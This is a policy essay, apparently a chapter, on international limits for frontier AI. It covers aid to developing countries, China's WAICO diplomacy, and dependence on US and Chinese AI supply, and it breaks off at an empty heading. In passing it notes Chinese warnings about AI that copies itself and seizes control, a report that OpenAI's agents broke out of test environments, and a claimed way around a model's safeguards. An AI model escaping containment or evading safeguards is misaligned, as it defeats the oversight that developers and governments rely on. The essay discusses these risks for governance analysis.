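The regional pools of AI chips that participants proposed at Bridgetown could also serve as a benefit. They fit the conditions better than a shipment of chips because whoever runs a pool can see who is using it and cut off users who break the rules. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud providers could classify their customers' jobs to check that nobody is using shared computing power to train a high-risk model.

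Who controls the pool would matter a great deal. Kenya could base its plans on a pool run by a regional body under published rules, but it could hardly do so if an official in Washington could shut the pool down.

### What developing countries would be paid for

Most developing countries have no frontier programme to give up, so it isn't obvious what frontier states would get in return for benefits. Some could help limit the spread of AI. Malaysia, for example, has large data centres and could refuse to host unapproved training runs or let restricted chips pass through its ports. India could give up some of its freedom to build frontier models later, but would surely want a lot in return. Almost any country could screen orders for synthetic DNA, report AI incidents or test models in its own languages, and it would be fair to pay poor countries for this work.

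Votes are the worst kind of support to seek in exchange for benefits, because once a government has voted, the provider has what it wanted and little reason to continue the benefits.

A country such as Malawi should not need payment to support a limit on frontier training, because the limit protects it. In the earlier model, the frontier state's preferred ceiling of 8 leaves the non-frontier state 48 units worse off than it would be with no AI. Lowering the ceiling to 4 would cut that loss to 8. A grant would have to be worth 40 units to help as much, but the lower ceiling would reduce the frontier state's gain by only 8 units, from 32 to 24.

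On these invented numbers, the states that want restraint should pay the state that builds AI, not the other way around. Malawi can't pay the United States to slow down, but a large group of countries has customers that frontier companies want.

### Making market access conditional

allAfrica reports that President Macron suggested in a video message at Bridgetown that companies must agree to the principles of his Paris Call before they get access to markets. This reverses the usual bargain, because importing countries would provide the benefit, market access, and frontier companies would accept the limits.

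Suppose independent testing costs a company $500 million a year, and each of 20 countries brings it $50 million in annual profit. If only one country required the testing for market access, the company would lose less by leaving than by complying. If all 20 required it, the company would stand to lose $1 billion, so the testing would be worthwhile. The EU market is large enough to make testing worthwhile on its own, and smaller countries could add to the pressure by adopting the same requirement.

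Market access meets most of the conditions. Governments can withhold it, companies benefit from it by selling, and it spreads no technology beyond what they already sell. But withholding it would not affect models that a company uses only internally. Macron's condition also would not enforce any thresholds, because the Paris Call has none. The United States, which has threatened tariffs over foreign digital rules, might also retaliate against any country that turned American companies away.

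Other proposals apply the condition to countries instead of companies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews one by Trager and colleagues. An international organisation would certify that states meet safety standards, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes denying advanced chips to states without certified rules.

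These designs put strong pressure on a state that wants to host dangerous training, but they could also cut off a harmless state that merely lacks regulators. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN finding that 118 countries belonged to none of seven recent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, so many governments would start far behind. Without something like Montreal's grace period and fund, certification would be another barrier for them, of the kind Pakistan called gatekeeping.

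### Sharing without spreading the danger

Sharing access to AI can increase its dangers, as nuclear assistance to India increased nuclear dangers. Dennis and colleagues warn that the added harm could outweigh the benefits of sharing. If frontier states gave away model weights as a reward for signing an agreement, they could not take them back from a signatory that cheated.

Companies can offer safer benefits by providing models through their own servers, with safeguards and monitoring, or by offering narrow tools for medicine and farming. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States could trade benefits for safety agreements, suggests sharing models one to three generations behind the best. But a model's age is a poor guide to its danger, since a year-old Claude Mythos Preview could still find flaws in a bank's software. Providers should decide what to share by testing what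 a model can do.

If countries get access through a company's servers, the provider can cut off a country that breaks the agreement, but it can also cut one off for how it votes. Governments saw how quickly access could end in June 2026, when an American order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's most advanced models. An agreement could require notice and an independent ruling before anyone lost access, but a frontier state might ignore both requirements in a crisis.

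Dennis and colleagues describe a more cynical possibility, in which a frontier state imposes new export controls on technology that would have spread through ordinary trade, then offers to relax them in exchange for support. In the formula above, this lowers s, the share that outsiders get, so joining looks more attractive even though the frontier state has given nothing. Recipients should compare any offer with what they could have bought before the controls, and with China's offers of training and models, which may come with different conditions.

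### Broken promises

Poor countries have good reason to distrust promises of future help. A recent example is the Cali Fund, which came out of the UN's biodiversity talks and began operating in February 2025. It asks companies that profit from nature's genetic data to contribute one per cent of profits or 0.1 per cent of turnover. Its designers thought it might raise $1 billion a year. The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) reports that three companies had paid in a total of $7,085 by October 2026. Payment is voluntary, and a company has little reason to contribute when its competitors don't.

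| Promise or target | What happened |
|---|---|
| Rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid | Five of 31 did so in 2023 |
| $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020 | Donors reached it in 2022 |
| Two billion COVID-19 vaccine doses through the COVAX programme by the end of 2021 | Fewer than one billion delivered |
| Perhaps $1 billion a year for the Cali Fund | $7,085 in its first 20 months |

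The AI fund is voluntary too, and $3 billion is a lot to raise through voluntary contributions. A binding levy would be more reliable, but it would need the consent of the companies' home governments.

Negotiators could make promises more credible by putting money into escrow before the limits take effect, or by making each new duty depend on the previous payment. *Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends small, reversible steps of this kind. It also warns that a country with a decisive lead in AI might eventually be able to break any agreement with few consequences. If that is right, recipients should ask for most of their benefits early, while frontier states still need their cooperation.

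### Holding a threshold hostage

A government might also refuse to support a limit it favours until others offer it something in return. Under a consensus rule, even a state with nothing at stake could do this. Indonesia's refusal to share flu samples shows that withholding cooperation can be effective, and arguably fair, but also dangerous if an outbreak starts during the dispute.

Payment can encourage the activity it is supposed to end. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories in China and India earned carbon credits for destroying a greenhouse gas that was a by-product of making refrigerants. The credits were worth far more than it cost to destroy the gas, and some factories appeared to produce extra gas to be paid for destroying it. The EU stopped accepting those credits in 2013. If frontier states paid countries to abandon large AI projects, some governments might announce projects just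 to be paid for abandoning them.

The Montreal Protocol's fund limited this problem by covering only the agreed extra cost of complying. A similar AI fund could pay Malawi to run an incident response team and screen DNA orders. Malawi would get nothing for promising not to train a frontier model or for withholding its vote.

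## China's AI diplomacy with developing countries

China offers developing countries training, technology and a part in writing AI rules. In return it mostly wants their diplomatic support, and it does not ask them to accept risk limits. China also has frontier AI companies that it could hold to a threshold, as does the United States but not Finland or Barbados.

### What China has proposed since 2023

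President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It calls on developers to keep AI under human control, and on governments to test systems and manage them according to risk. It also states that every country, whatever its size or political system, has an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes exclusive groups, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology, a phrase plainly aimed at American export controls.

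On July 1, 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. More than 140 states sponsored it. The United States also supported it, so the number of sponsors doesn't measure China's following. A few months earlier China had co-sponsored an American resolution that, as Cai and Guan note, also dealt with the digital divide and the needs of developing countries. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes the Chinese resolution as linking AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty.

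China and Zambia then set up a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building at the UN. Basu counts 80 members, including some UN bodies. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point action plan and proposed a new international organisation, which 29 countries founded a year later.

| Initiative | Catastrophic risk and loss of control | Access and sovereignty |
|---|---|---|
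| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Human control of AI; tests according to risk; no threshold | Equal right to develop and use AI; opposition to exclusive groups |
| General Assembly resolution, 2024 | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI; nothing on loss of control | Training and technology transfer on agreed terms; civilian AI only |
| Group of Friends, 2024 | No limits; holds seminars and discussions | Skills and infrastructure for developing countries |
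| Action plan, 2025 | Tests, shared information on threats, emergency response; no threshold | Infrastructure, open-source AI and capacity; the UN as the main channel |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | Aims at safe and trustworthy AI; no known power to set limits | Access, training and open-source AI, with respect for sovereignty |

Chinese diplomats have therefore mentioned safety in almost every text, but always in general terms. None of these texts sets a capability level at which a developer would have to stop. The statements about access are more specific, but the firm offers are small. At the launch of the new organisation, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is 1,000 places a year, or about eight for each developing country.

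### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is headquartered in Shanghai and is independent of the UN, although Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing on July 16, 2026. He called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more countries signed at the end of July. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members, according to Xinhua's report of a foreign ministry briefing.

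*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards, lists WAICO's first 37 members. About 33 of them, not counting China, are developing countries, a quarter of all those in the UN. The list includes Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan and South Africa, but not India, Nigeria, Bangladesh, Mexico or Türkiye. India's World, an Indian foreign affairs magazine, points out that no Western country or close Western ally is among the founders.

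According to SESEC, a Council makes WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The organisation will train people, match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support the UN's work. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, adds that WAICO will harmonise technical standards. Neither account mentions inspectors, thresholds or any power to halt a training run.

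The organisation is also not yet fully running. China's legislature approved the founding agreement on November 6, making China the first member to ratify it, and the foreign ministry was still talking about getting the organisation into operation. An analyst at CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, said China's bid for leadership was, for now, "more aspirational than impactful".

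WAICO could still affect thresholds through its technical standards. Shared tests for dangerous capabilities would let Zambia or Laos check a model without inventing their own method. But a WAICO limit on building frontier AI would cover the companies of only one member, China, and would not apply to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### What Chinese officials say about loss of control

China's domestic documents discuss catastrophic AI risks more directly than its diplomatic ones. In September 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards published an AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework listed several future dangers, including AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself and tries to take control from humans. A second version, published a year later, warned that loss of control could threaten human survival. It also covered models that spread knowledge of nuclear, biological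 and chemical weapons, and recommended circuit breakers so that people could intervene in an extreme situation.

These are much the same dangers as in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies. The second version also grades risks by a system's purpose, its capability and how widely people use it. But the framework is guidance, and none of its grades sets a capability level at which a developer must halt. China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, require a security assessment before a company offers certain services to the public. Much of the testing under these rules concerns what a chatbot tells its users, including about politics, and a chatbot that gives politically acceptable answers could still help someone make a virus.

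The word "controllable" is similarly ambiguous. Xi used it again in Shanghai when he promised "safe, reliable and controllable" AI. It can mean that people can stop a system that misbehaves, but Chinese officials also use it for technology that foreigners can't cut off. Basu argues that Beijing sees AI governance mainly as a way to entrench state control. A government could protect its technology from foreign cutoffs and entrench state control without making a powerful model any less likely to escape its developer.

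China raised the risk of losing control of AI when the UN Security Council first discussed the technology, in July 2023. Ambassador Zhang Jun said AI must not become a "runaway horse", as SCMP's *China says AI should not become a ‘runaway horse’* reports. He presented five principles for governing AI, according to China Daily (2023), and wanted humans to still be able to press a pause button at critical moments.

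Three years later, on September 23, 2026, the Council met again after OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments. Zhang's successor, Fu Cong, started from a different concern. Yicai, a Chinese financial news service, reports that he defended every country's right to choose its own AI technology and criticised "small circles" that force states to take sides. He argued that such blocs are themselves dangerous because they lead to incompatible systems and standards, and he encouraged open-source AI.

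Fu then asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation against both "endogenous" risks, which come from AI itself, and the harms that follow from its use. He said humans must always keep the final decision over military AI. His request for cross-border cooperation is similar to one made at the same meeting by Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel. According to Xinhua, Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way of reporting them.

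In the reported remarks, Fu joined neither the French minister in supporting limits on the pace of frontier development nor the American delegate in rejecting a pause. China was also not among the known signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call for control or of the Paris Call.

China's promotion of open-source AI to developing countries fits badly with its own safety guidance. The 2025 framework warns that open-source models can pass their flaws on to everything built with them and help criminals make malicious versions, but Chinese diplomats give few such warnings. Both China and the countries that want cheap models have good commercial reasons to favor open-source AI, but a serious threshold for biological weapons would at some point have to apply to open models too.

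### China as a collector of votes

Many Western analysts expect China to loosen limits. They think it is gathering votes for an agenda that puts development first, opposes export controls and leaves each state to set its own limits. Basu predicts that China will use WAICO to work out common positions and then take them to the UN. WAICO's 38 members would supply 39 per cent of the 97 votes needed for a majority of the General Assembly's full membership. Such a bloc could keep strict language out of a resolution, or at least force the sponsors to make other concessions to include it.

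There is strong evidence that China wants looser limits on the spread of AI. Its diplomats objected to exclusive groups in 2023 and 2026, in nearly the same terms. If they persuaded most developing countries to treat any restriction on chips or model weights as an attack on their development, governments would find it much harder to agree to limit access to the most dangerous models.

It is harder to show that China works against limits on building AI. The texts in the table don't address how capable a model may become, but that doesn't mean China opposes a limit. According to 尚 and 谭, the statement at the Council meeting that states should decide on controls at the national level came from Russia's deputy ambassador. China's emphasis on sovereignty suggests a similar view, but a country can decide for itself which AI products to buy and still accept a shared limit on what anyone builds.

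A vague text can still do harm. If 38 governments adopt "safe and trustworthy AI" as their common position, their diplomats may feel they have dealt with safety and move on to the chapter on computing power.

### China as a sponsor of strict limits

On the opposite account, if Chinese leaders believe the framework's warnings about human survival, China could persuade many states to accept limits that they would reject from the West. Pakistan's fear of gatekeeping shows why this is possible. A government that suspects that a safety rule protects American companies may trust the same rule more if it comes from a country that American export controls also hurt.

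Suppose a developing country gains 10 by accepting a limit proposed in good faith, and loses 15 by accepting one designed to shut it out. Its government should accept if it puts the chance of a trick below 40 per cent. If it puts that chance at 50 per cent for an American proposal, the expected value of accepting is −2.5 and it should refuse. If it puts the chance at 20 per cent for a Chinese proposal with the same text, the expected value is 5 and it should accept.

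India, which has a disputed border with China, would probably be more suspicious of a Chinese proposal than an American one, so Chinese sponsorship might gain Pakistan's support but lose India's. A joint proposal from the United States and China would be better than one from either alone, since it would be hard to dismiss as a trick by one against the other. Some governments would still suspect both countries of protecting their lead in AI.

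The one modest precedent for a shared red line is the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side had to give up much. On frontier AI, China has not yet done what this account requires. It attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the ministers' plan for thresholds. It also founded an organisation with no reported safety duties for its members, who would probably have accepted some in July 2026.

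That could change quickly, because China can tighten a threshold without persuading anyone else. If it turned the loss-of-control passages of its framework into binding rules for DeepSeek, Alibaba and its other leading developers, those rules would cover more frontier AI than a treaty signed by all the developing countries in WAICO.

### Developing countries as the source

Perhaps China follows developing countries more than it leads them. Developing countries were asking for technology transfer long before AI mattered, most famously in the General Assembly's 1974 declaration on a new economic order. In September 2026, Bangladesh asked for affordable technology and India claimed the right to its own models, and neither is listed as a member of WAICO. India's summit had already produced a declaration about access that did not mention risk. According to Xinhua, Xi presented WAICO as an answer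 to the call of the Global South, which is flattering to China but consistent with this chronology.

Cai and Guan, writing from a Chinese university, do not expect developing countries to form a bloc. In their account, most African states put development first, South-East Asian states balance several sets of rules, and India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates seek autonomy. Small island states in the Pacific and the Caribbean rely on templates from outside organisations. Cai and Guan think these countries will cooperate loosely on matters such as affordable computing power, open models and data in local languages, but they do not list catastrophic risk among these matters.

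The island states may be the easiest to influence, since they have few officials to write their own rules, but China is not the only possible source of that influence. According to Xinhua, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados told the Bridgetown summit that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that can't understand or regulate AI systems can't protect its people. Chinese officials link the two subjects in much the same way, but China did not organise the summit. Mottley went on to support international control of frontier models.

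### Whether states close to China behave differently

If China is collecting votes against strict limits, the states closest to it should be less supportive of calls for control than other states. If it is sponsoring strict limits, those states should be more supportive, and their support should follow a Chinese proposal. If the states already held their views, closeness to China should make little difference. WAICO membership is a crude measure of closeness, but it allows a first test.

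| Developing countries | Number | Backed the Seoul plan for thresholds, 2024 | Signed the Call for Control at launch, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In WAICO, apart from China | about 33 | 2 (6%) | 3 (9%) |
| Not in WAICO | about 96 | 7 (7%) | 2 (2%) |

WAICO members were as likely as other developing countries to back the Seoul plan, and more likely to sign the Call for Control. But the difference on the Call for Control rests on only five signatures. If membership made no difference, three or more of the five signatories would be members by chance about one time in ten. So the table doesn't show that closeness to China makes a government stricter, though it is some evidence against the view that closeness makes a government laxer.

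Ishaq Dar signed the WAICO agreement for Pakistan in July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). In a Security Council debate in September, he called for limits on AI's future capabilities, going well beyond anything Fu Cong is reported to have said there. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan praised China's leadership in Shanghai and signed the Call for Control two months later. If Beijing wanted its partners not to sign the Call, it failed to dissuade Kazakhstan, one of its closest neighbours.

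Brazil and South Africa, which also asked at the UN for rules or a role in writing them, belong to WAICO too. Argentina and Nigeria, the two governments that sounded most hostile to precaution at the UN, are not listed as members. Argentina under Milei is closer to the United States than to China.

Formal votes offer less evidence, because the General Assembly adopted China's resolution on capacity-building by consensus. An earlier vote, in December 2023, is more useful. The Assembly passed a resolution on the urgent need to deal with autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. China abstained, but Brazil, Pakistan and South Africa voted in favour. These three countries were willing to go further than China on a question of human control, at least in a non-binding resolution.

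States close to China do sign its language on access. Leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a bloc that includes China, Russia, Pakistan and India, welcomed the Group of Friends and promised voluntary cooperation on AI infrastructure, according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. India's membership suggests that signing such language commits a state to little. Basu wrote in May that developing countries had not backed China's new institutions. The founding of WAICO has made that statement out of date, but his doubt that they would adopt China's whole outlook has held up well.

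On this evidence, developing countries' own interests explain their positions better than Chinese influence does. China amplifies their demand for access and gives it a permanent office in Shanghai, which adds to the pressure against limits on spreading AI. China has had little visible effect on their views about limits on building AI. The comparison is limited because governments like Kazakhstan's and Kenya's join many organisations and could have signed on both sides out of habit. It also misses states that stayed silent to avoid annoying Beijing.

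A better test would be a question on which China has made clear what it wants and its partners disagree. Such a question could arise in WAICO's Council. If Pakistan proposed a ceiling on frontier capabilities there, China would have to either accept a limit on its own companies or oppose the proposal in front of the countries it invited.

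## Dependence on American and Chinese AI technology

A government that depends on foreign AI might keep quiet about the dangers of AI for fear that the supplier, or the supplier's government, will cut it off. Almost every non-frontier state gets much of its AI technology stack (chips, data centres, cloud services, models and applications) from American or Chinese companies. If that fear keeps these states quiet, their speeches and signatures understate how strict a threshold they would vote for without it. There is little direct evidence that it does, and several heavily dependent states have called for control of frontier AI anyway.

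### What a foreign supplier can cut off

| Layer | Main suppliers | What outsiders can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | American designers, with most production in Taiwan | New shipments, and legally also some uses of chips already delivered |
| Data centres | Local or foreign owners using imported chips | Expansion and repairs |
| Cloud services | American companies, with Chinese competitors | A customer's whole account |
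| Closed models | American companies | Access, within hours |
| Open-weight models | Mostly Chinese developers | Future versions, but not copies already downloaded |
| Applications | Local and foreign companies | Anything that runs on a closed model or a foreign cloud |

Few countries could replace the lower layers on their own. Europe has about a tenth of the operating AI computing power of the United States, according to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, and most countries in Africa, South Asia and Latin America have far less than Europe. Newer techniques let data centres in different countries share one training run, but nobody has shown that they work at the scale of the largest models, and they don't increase the total number of chips available.

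Open-weight models are the exception, because developers can keep using them once they have downloaded the weights. A Kenyan developer who has downloaded a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, can still run it if Chinese officials object to Kenya's public statements. Microsoft, which sells competing products, estimated in January 2026 that people in Africa used DeepSeek's models two to four times as much as people in other regions. But much of this use is probably through DeepSeek's own app, which the company could switch off.

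Governments that rely on Chinese open models therefore have little reason to fear speaking up. They do have an interest in getting the next free version, which a ban on open-weight releases would prevent. This kind of dependence is more likely to strengthen their resistance to limits on spreading AI than to keep them quiet about limits on building it.

### American export packages

The US government wants more countries to build on American technology. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to export "full-stack" AI packages. According to the law firm Steptoe, a package combines chips and servers, AI models and security software, data systems, and services such as cloud storage. Groups of companies could submit proposals from April to June 2026, and the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026) reports 78 applications. American officials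 had also announced a new World Bank fund and other financing at the New Delhi summit to help countries adopt AI.

A country that buys every layer from one group of companies will find it hard to replace any of them. The packages could also spread safety rules to other countries. The programme aims to build the world's AI infrastructure on American "technology, standards, and values", according to a senior official quoted by the International Trade Administration. If those standards included tests for dangerous capabilities, importing countries would get better checks without negotiating for them, but the United States would choose the tests.

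The State Department runs a related initiative called Pax Silica, which aims to secure the supply of minerals, energy and chips for AI. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) reports that seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025 and that the declaration had 25 signatories by August. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, calls the declaration non-binding.

Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, has presented it as an alternative to efforts such as the UN's Global Digital Compact, according to Brussels Report (2026). Every government has a seat at the UN. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) names 21 of Pax Silica's 24 members as of June, and none of those 21 is African. If important decisions about AI moved to Pax Silica, most developing countries would lose even the chance to be heard that they have now.

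### Conditions in declarations and trade deals

A supplier's government could make a deal depend on the buyer's silence about AI risk. No published agreement seems to contain this condition openly, but the joint statement that India and the United States issued in February 2026 commits India to a view about risk. According to NDTV, it calls failure to lead in AI a greater danger to democracies than AI's rapid advance, and promises to move "beyond the paralysis of fear". The two governments also planned to cooperate on chips, minerals, data centres and access to high-end computing.

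India wanted that computing power, and Raja Mohan (2026) writes in *India and the United States* that the partnership deepens India's integration into American chip supply chains and computing-access arrangements. Nobody has published evidence that Washington demanded the statement's wording in return, and Indian officials had their own reasons to prefer light rules, including a domestic AI industry. The statement would make it awkward for India to call for a halt to training, though it sets no penalty for doing so.

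In June, 35 countries and regions signed a milder version, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). It supports "pro-growth" regulation, investment in data centres and the development of both open and closed models. It doesn't mention catastrophic risk or thresholds, and it drops the line about fear. Helberg said its message was that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". A government could agree with that and still want to ban a few very dangerous systems.

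Trade agreements can bind governments more tightly. Malaysia and Cambodia signed agreements with the United States in October 2025, and Indonesia followed in February 2026, according to Simanjuntak (2026), a policy brief for the Asia Society. As signed, the Malaysian agreement requires the government to consult Washington before it makes a digital trade agreement with another country if that agreement could harm essential American interests. This requirement wouldn't stop Malaysia from supporting a UN text on AI thresholds, though a similar, broader clause would give American officials early warning and a chance to object.

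Some trade clauses could weaken checks on AI developers even though they don't mention AI safety. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, generally bars governments from demanding a product's source code or algorithms as a condition of sale. Regulators may still demand them for a specific investigation or examination. If Mexico wanted strict checks, the easiest way to get them might be to require every frontier developer to give outside testers full access before selling a model there. A developer could argue that such a general rule goes beyond the exception, and lawyers could spend years disputing whether model weights count as an algorithm.

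### Local companies and foreign advisers

Companies that profit from imported AI can influence their own government. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) explains that the American export programme will include partner countries' leading AI firms in its packages. Outside the programme, India's Tata Consultancy Services is giving Anthropic's Claude to 50,000 employees and building products on it. Such a company would lose money if a dispute with Washington interrupted its access, and ministers are likely to listen to it.

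The United Arab Emirates is the clearest documented case of companies being close to a negotiation. Its delegation to the June summit included the AI company G42, its subsidiary Core42 and the investment firm MGX, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). Their inclusion shows that the companies had access to officials, but not that they changed the government's position.

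G42's dependence on American chips also led it to propose a system in February that would continuously track where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. G42 wants to reassure American officials, but the system could help enforce a threshold because inspectors looking for a secret training run would need much the same information.

Suppliers can also influence officials by training and advising them. The White House announced a Tech Prosperity Corps, part of the Peace Corps, whose volunteers will help countries use AI in public services, and China offers training too. If all of a ministry's AI experts learned the subject from a supplier, they might know how to deploy a model quickly but never have considered when its developer should stop, even though the engineers who install the software are unlikely to advise ministers on catastrophic risk. This concern is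 plausible, but there seems to be no published case of such training changing a government's position on thresholds.

### The June order

On June 12, 2026, the US government showed how quickly it could cut off access to a closed model. It ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to the company's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To ensure compliance, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

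The letter didn't explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases. It wants governments to be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear and fair procedures. The administration lifted the restrictions around July 1, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

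The order therefore strictly limited the spread of AI, using an unpublished threshold, and governments outside the United States had no say in it. Only ten days earlier, the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO had joined Anthropic's programme for defenders.

### The November chip rule

A rule that took effect on November 19 restricts computing power rather than models. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from evading chip restrictions by renting computing power in other countries.

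According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with "significant" computing power. The cut-off is 12 million points on an official scale of chip performance. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the cut-off, far fewer than a frontier developer uses. Data centres that work as one unit count together. The rule also applies when an owner imports chips for somebody else and later starts using them for Chinese customers, so American control continues after the chips are exported.

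The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that companies there will pass them on. It exempts American-owned data centres in those countries, provided the exporter reports the sale. A Malaysian company must therefore apply for a licence that an American competitor in Malaysia may not need. This could shift Malaysian customers' dependence from American chips to American cloud services.

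Singapore reacted carefully. The government said it was studying the rule, which Garekar warns could end South-East Asia's data-centre boom (*Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, 2026). Its spokesperson called Singapore a trusted business hub and said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). Digital minister Josephine Teo sought "trusted access" to AI infrastructure (CNA, *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, 2026). The government seemed to want better terms for itself, which is understandable when its supplier was about to decide on its licences.

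### When a cut-off silences governments and when it provokes them

Fear of losing access should keep a government quiet only if speaking up makes the loss more likely. Suppose access to American AI is worth 100 to a country, and there is a 10 per cent chance of losing it this year. If a cut-off would apply to friends and critics alike, the expected loss is 10 whether or not the government speaks up. If officials decide on each country's licences separately, criticism might raise the chance to 15 per cent and the expected loss to 15.

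Whether a country should speak up also depends on how much difference it would make. If a stricter limit on frontier AI is worth 200 to the country, and its signature raises the chance of that limit by one percentage point, signing is worth 2. The country should therefore sign in the first case but not in the second.

Signing as a group changes the calculation. If 20 countries sign together, they might make the limit ten percentage points more likely, a gain of 20 for each. The United States would also find it harder to punish 20 countries than one, so each country's risk of punishment might rise by only one point, a loss of 1. They would all gain overall, although each would be tempted to let the other 19 sign without it. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning may explain why a government might say little in its own speeches and still join a collective call.

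The two American measures should therefore have different effects. The June order applied to everyone, including close allies, so governments gained nothing from having been polite. The November rule lets officials grant or refuse licences one at a time, which gives governments a reason to be agreeable while the rule lasts.

Even the June order led mostly to requests for more secure access. According to Simanjuntak, India asked the United States for reassurance that it would not happen again, and European leaders used the episode to argue for depending less on American models. Neither response included a call to stop building dangerous systems.

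Simanjuntak suggests that South-East Asian states could negotiate together and ask for notice before Washington restricts their access to frontier models. This would be a step towards common rules, because the United States could hardly promise notice without saying something about when it would restrict access. Simanjuntak doubts that the states will negotiate together, because those with the most minerals to offer, Indonesia and the Philippines, also have the most to gain from separate deals.

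### Whether dependent states kept quiet

The September call for control of frontier AI asked for mandatory testing and possibly a new international institution, while the American government rejects global governance of AI. If closeness to the United States kept governments from speaking out, members of Pax Silica should have been less likely than other countries to sign the call. The table leaves out the United States and counts a country as a member if The National named it as one in June, three months before the call.

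| Countries | Number | Signed the call at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, in Pax Silica | 15 | 7 (47%) |
| Rich, not in Pax Silica | about 47 | 8 (17%) |
| Developing, in Pax Silica | 4 | 1 (25%) |
| Developing, not in Pax Silica | about 126 | 4 (3%) |

Members were more likely to sign. Three members are missing from The National's list, but even if all three were rich countries that didn't sign, 39 per cent of rich members would still have signed. Excluding Norway and Finland, which launched the call, five of the 13 rich members on the list signed. Kazakhstan was the only developing member that signed.

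This overlap counts against the idea that a government must choose between American technology and public concern about AI. The Norwegian government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* presents membership as a way to strengthen the country's economy and security, and Norwegian ministers evidently saw no conflict with launching the call. The overlap doesn't mean that Pax Silica makes governments stricter, because rich countries with many diplomats and good relations with Norway are likely to join both Pax Silica and the call.

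The UAE and Bahrain are harder to reconcile with the silencing argument, because they signed both the June statement on opportunity and the September call. The UAE signed even though it has a great deal to lose, since G42's plans depend on American chips. Singapore, which helped found Pax Silica, also signed the call. Simanjuntak interprets its Pax Silica membership as part of balancing a Chinese-leaning economy with American-leaning defence, and a government practised at this may be good at judging which statements Washington will tolerate.

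Kenya has ties to American suppliers as well. In 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a billion-dollar plan for the country that included a geothermal-powered data centre. Kenya also belongs to China's new AI organisation, so it has another supplier and should find it easier to speak freely.

But the call may have been too mild to show whether dependent governments would risk American punishment. The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland names no company or country, and its only request is that governments "explore" creating the institution, so American officials had little reason to punish anyone for signing it. A demand that the United States stop a particular training run would be a much harder test, and no dependent government is known to have made such a demand.

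The November rule shows no sign of punishment either. Of the five countries it added to the licence list, only Singapore had signed the call at launch, and most signatories were not added. The government's stated worry about chips reaching China explains the choice better.

### Telling fear from indifference

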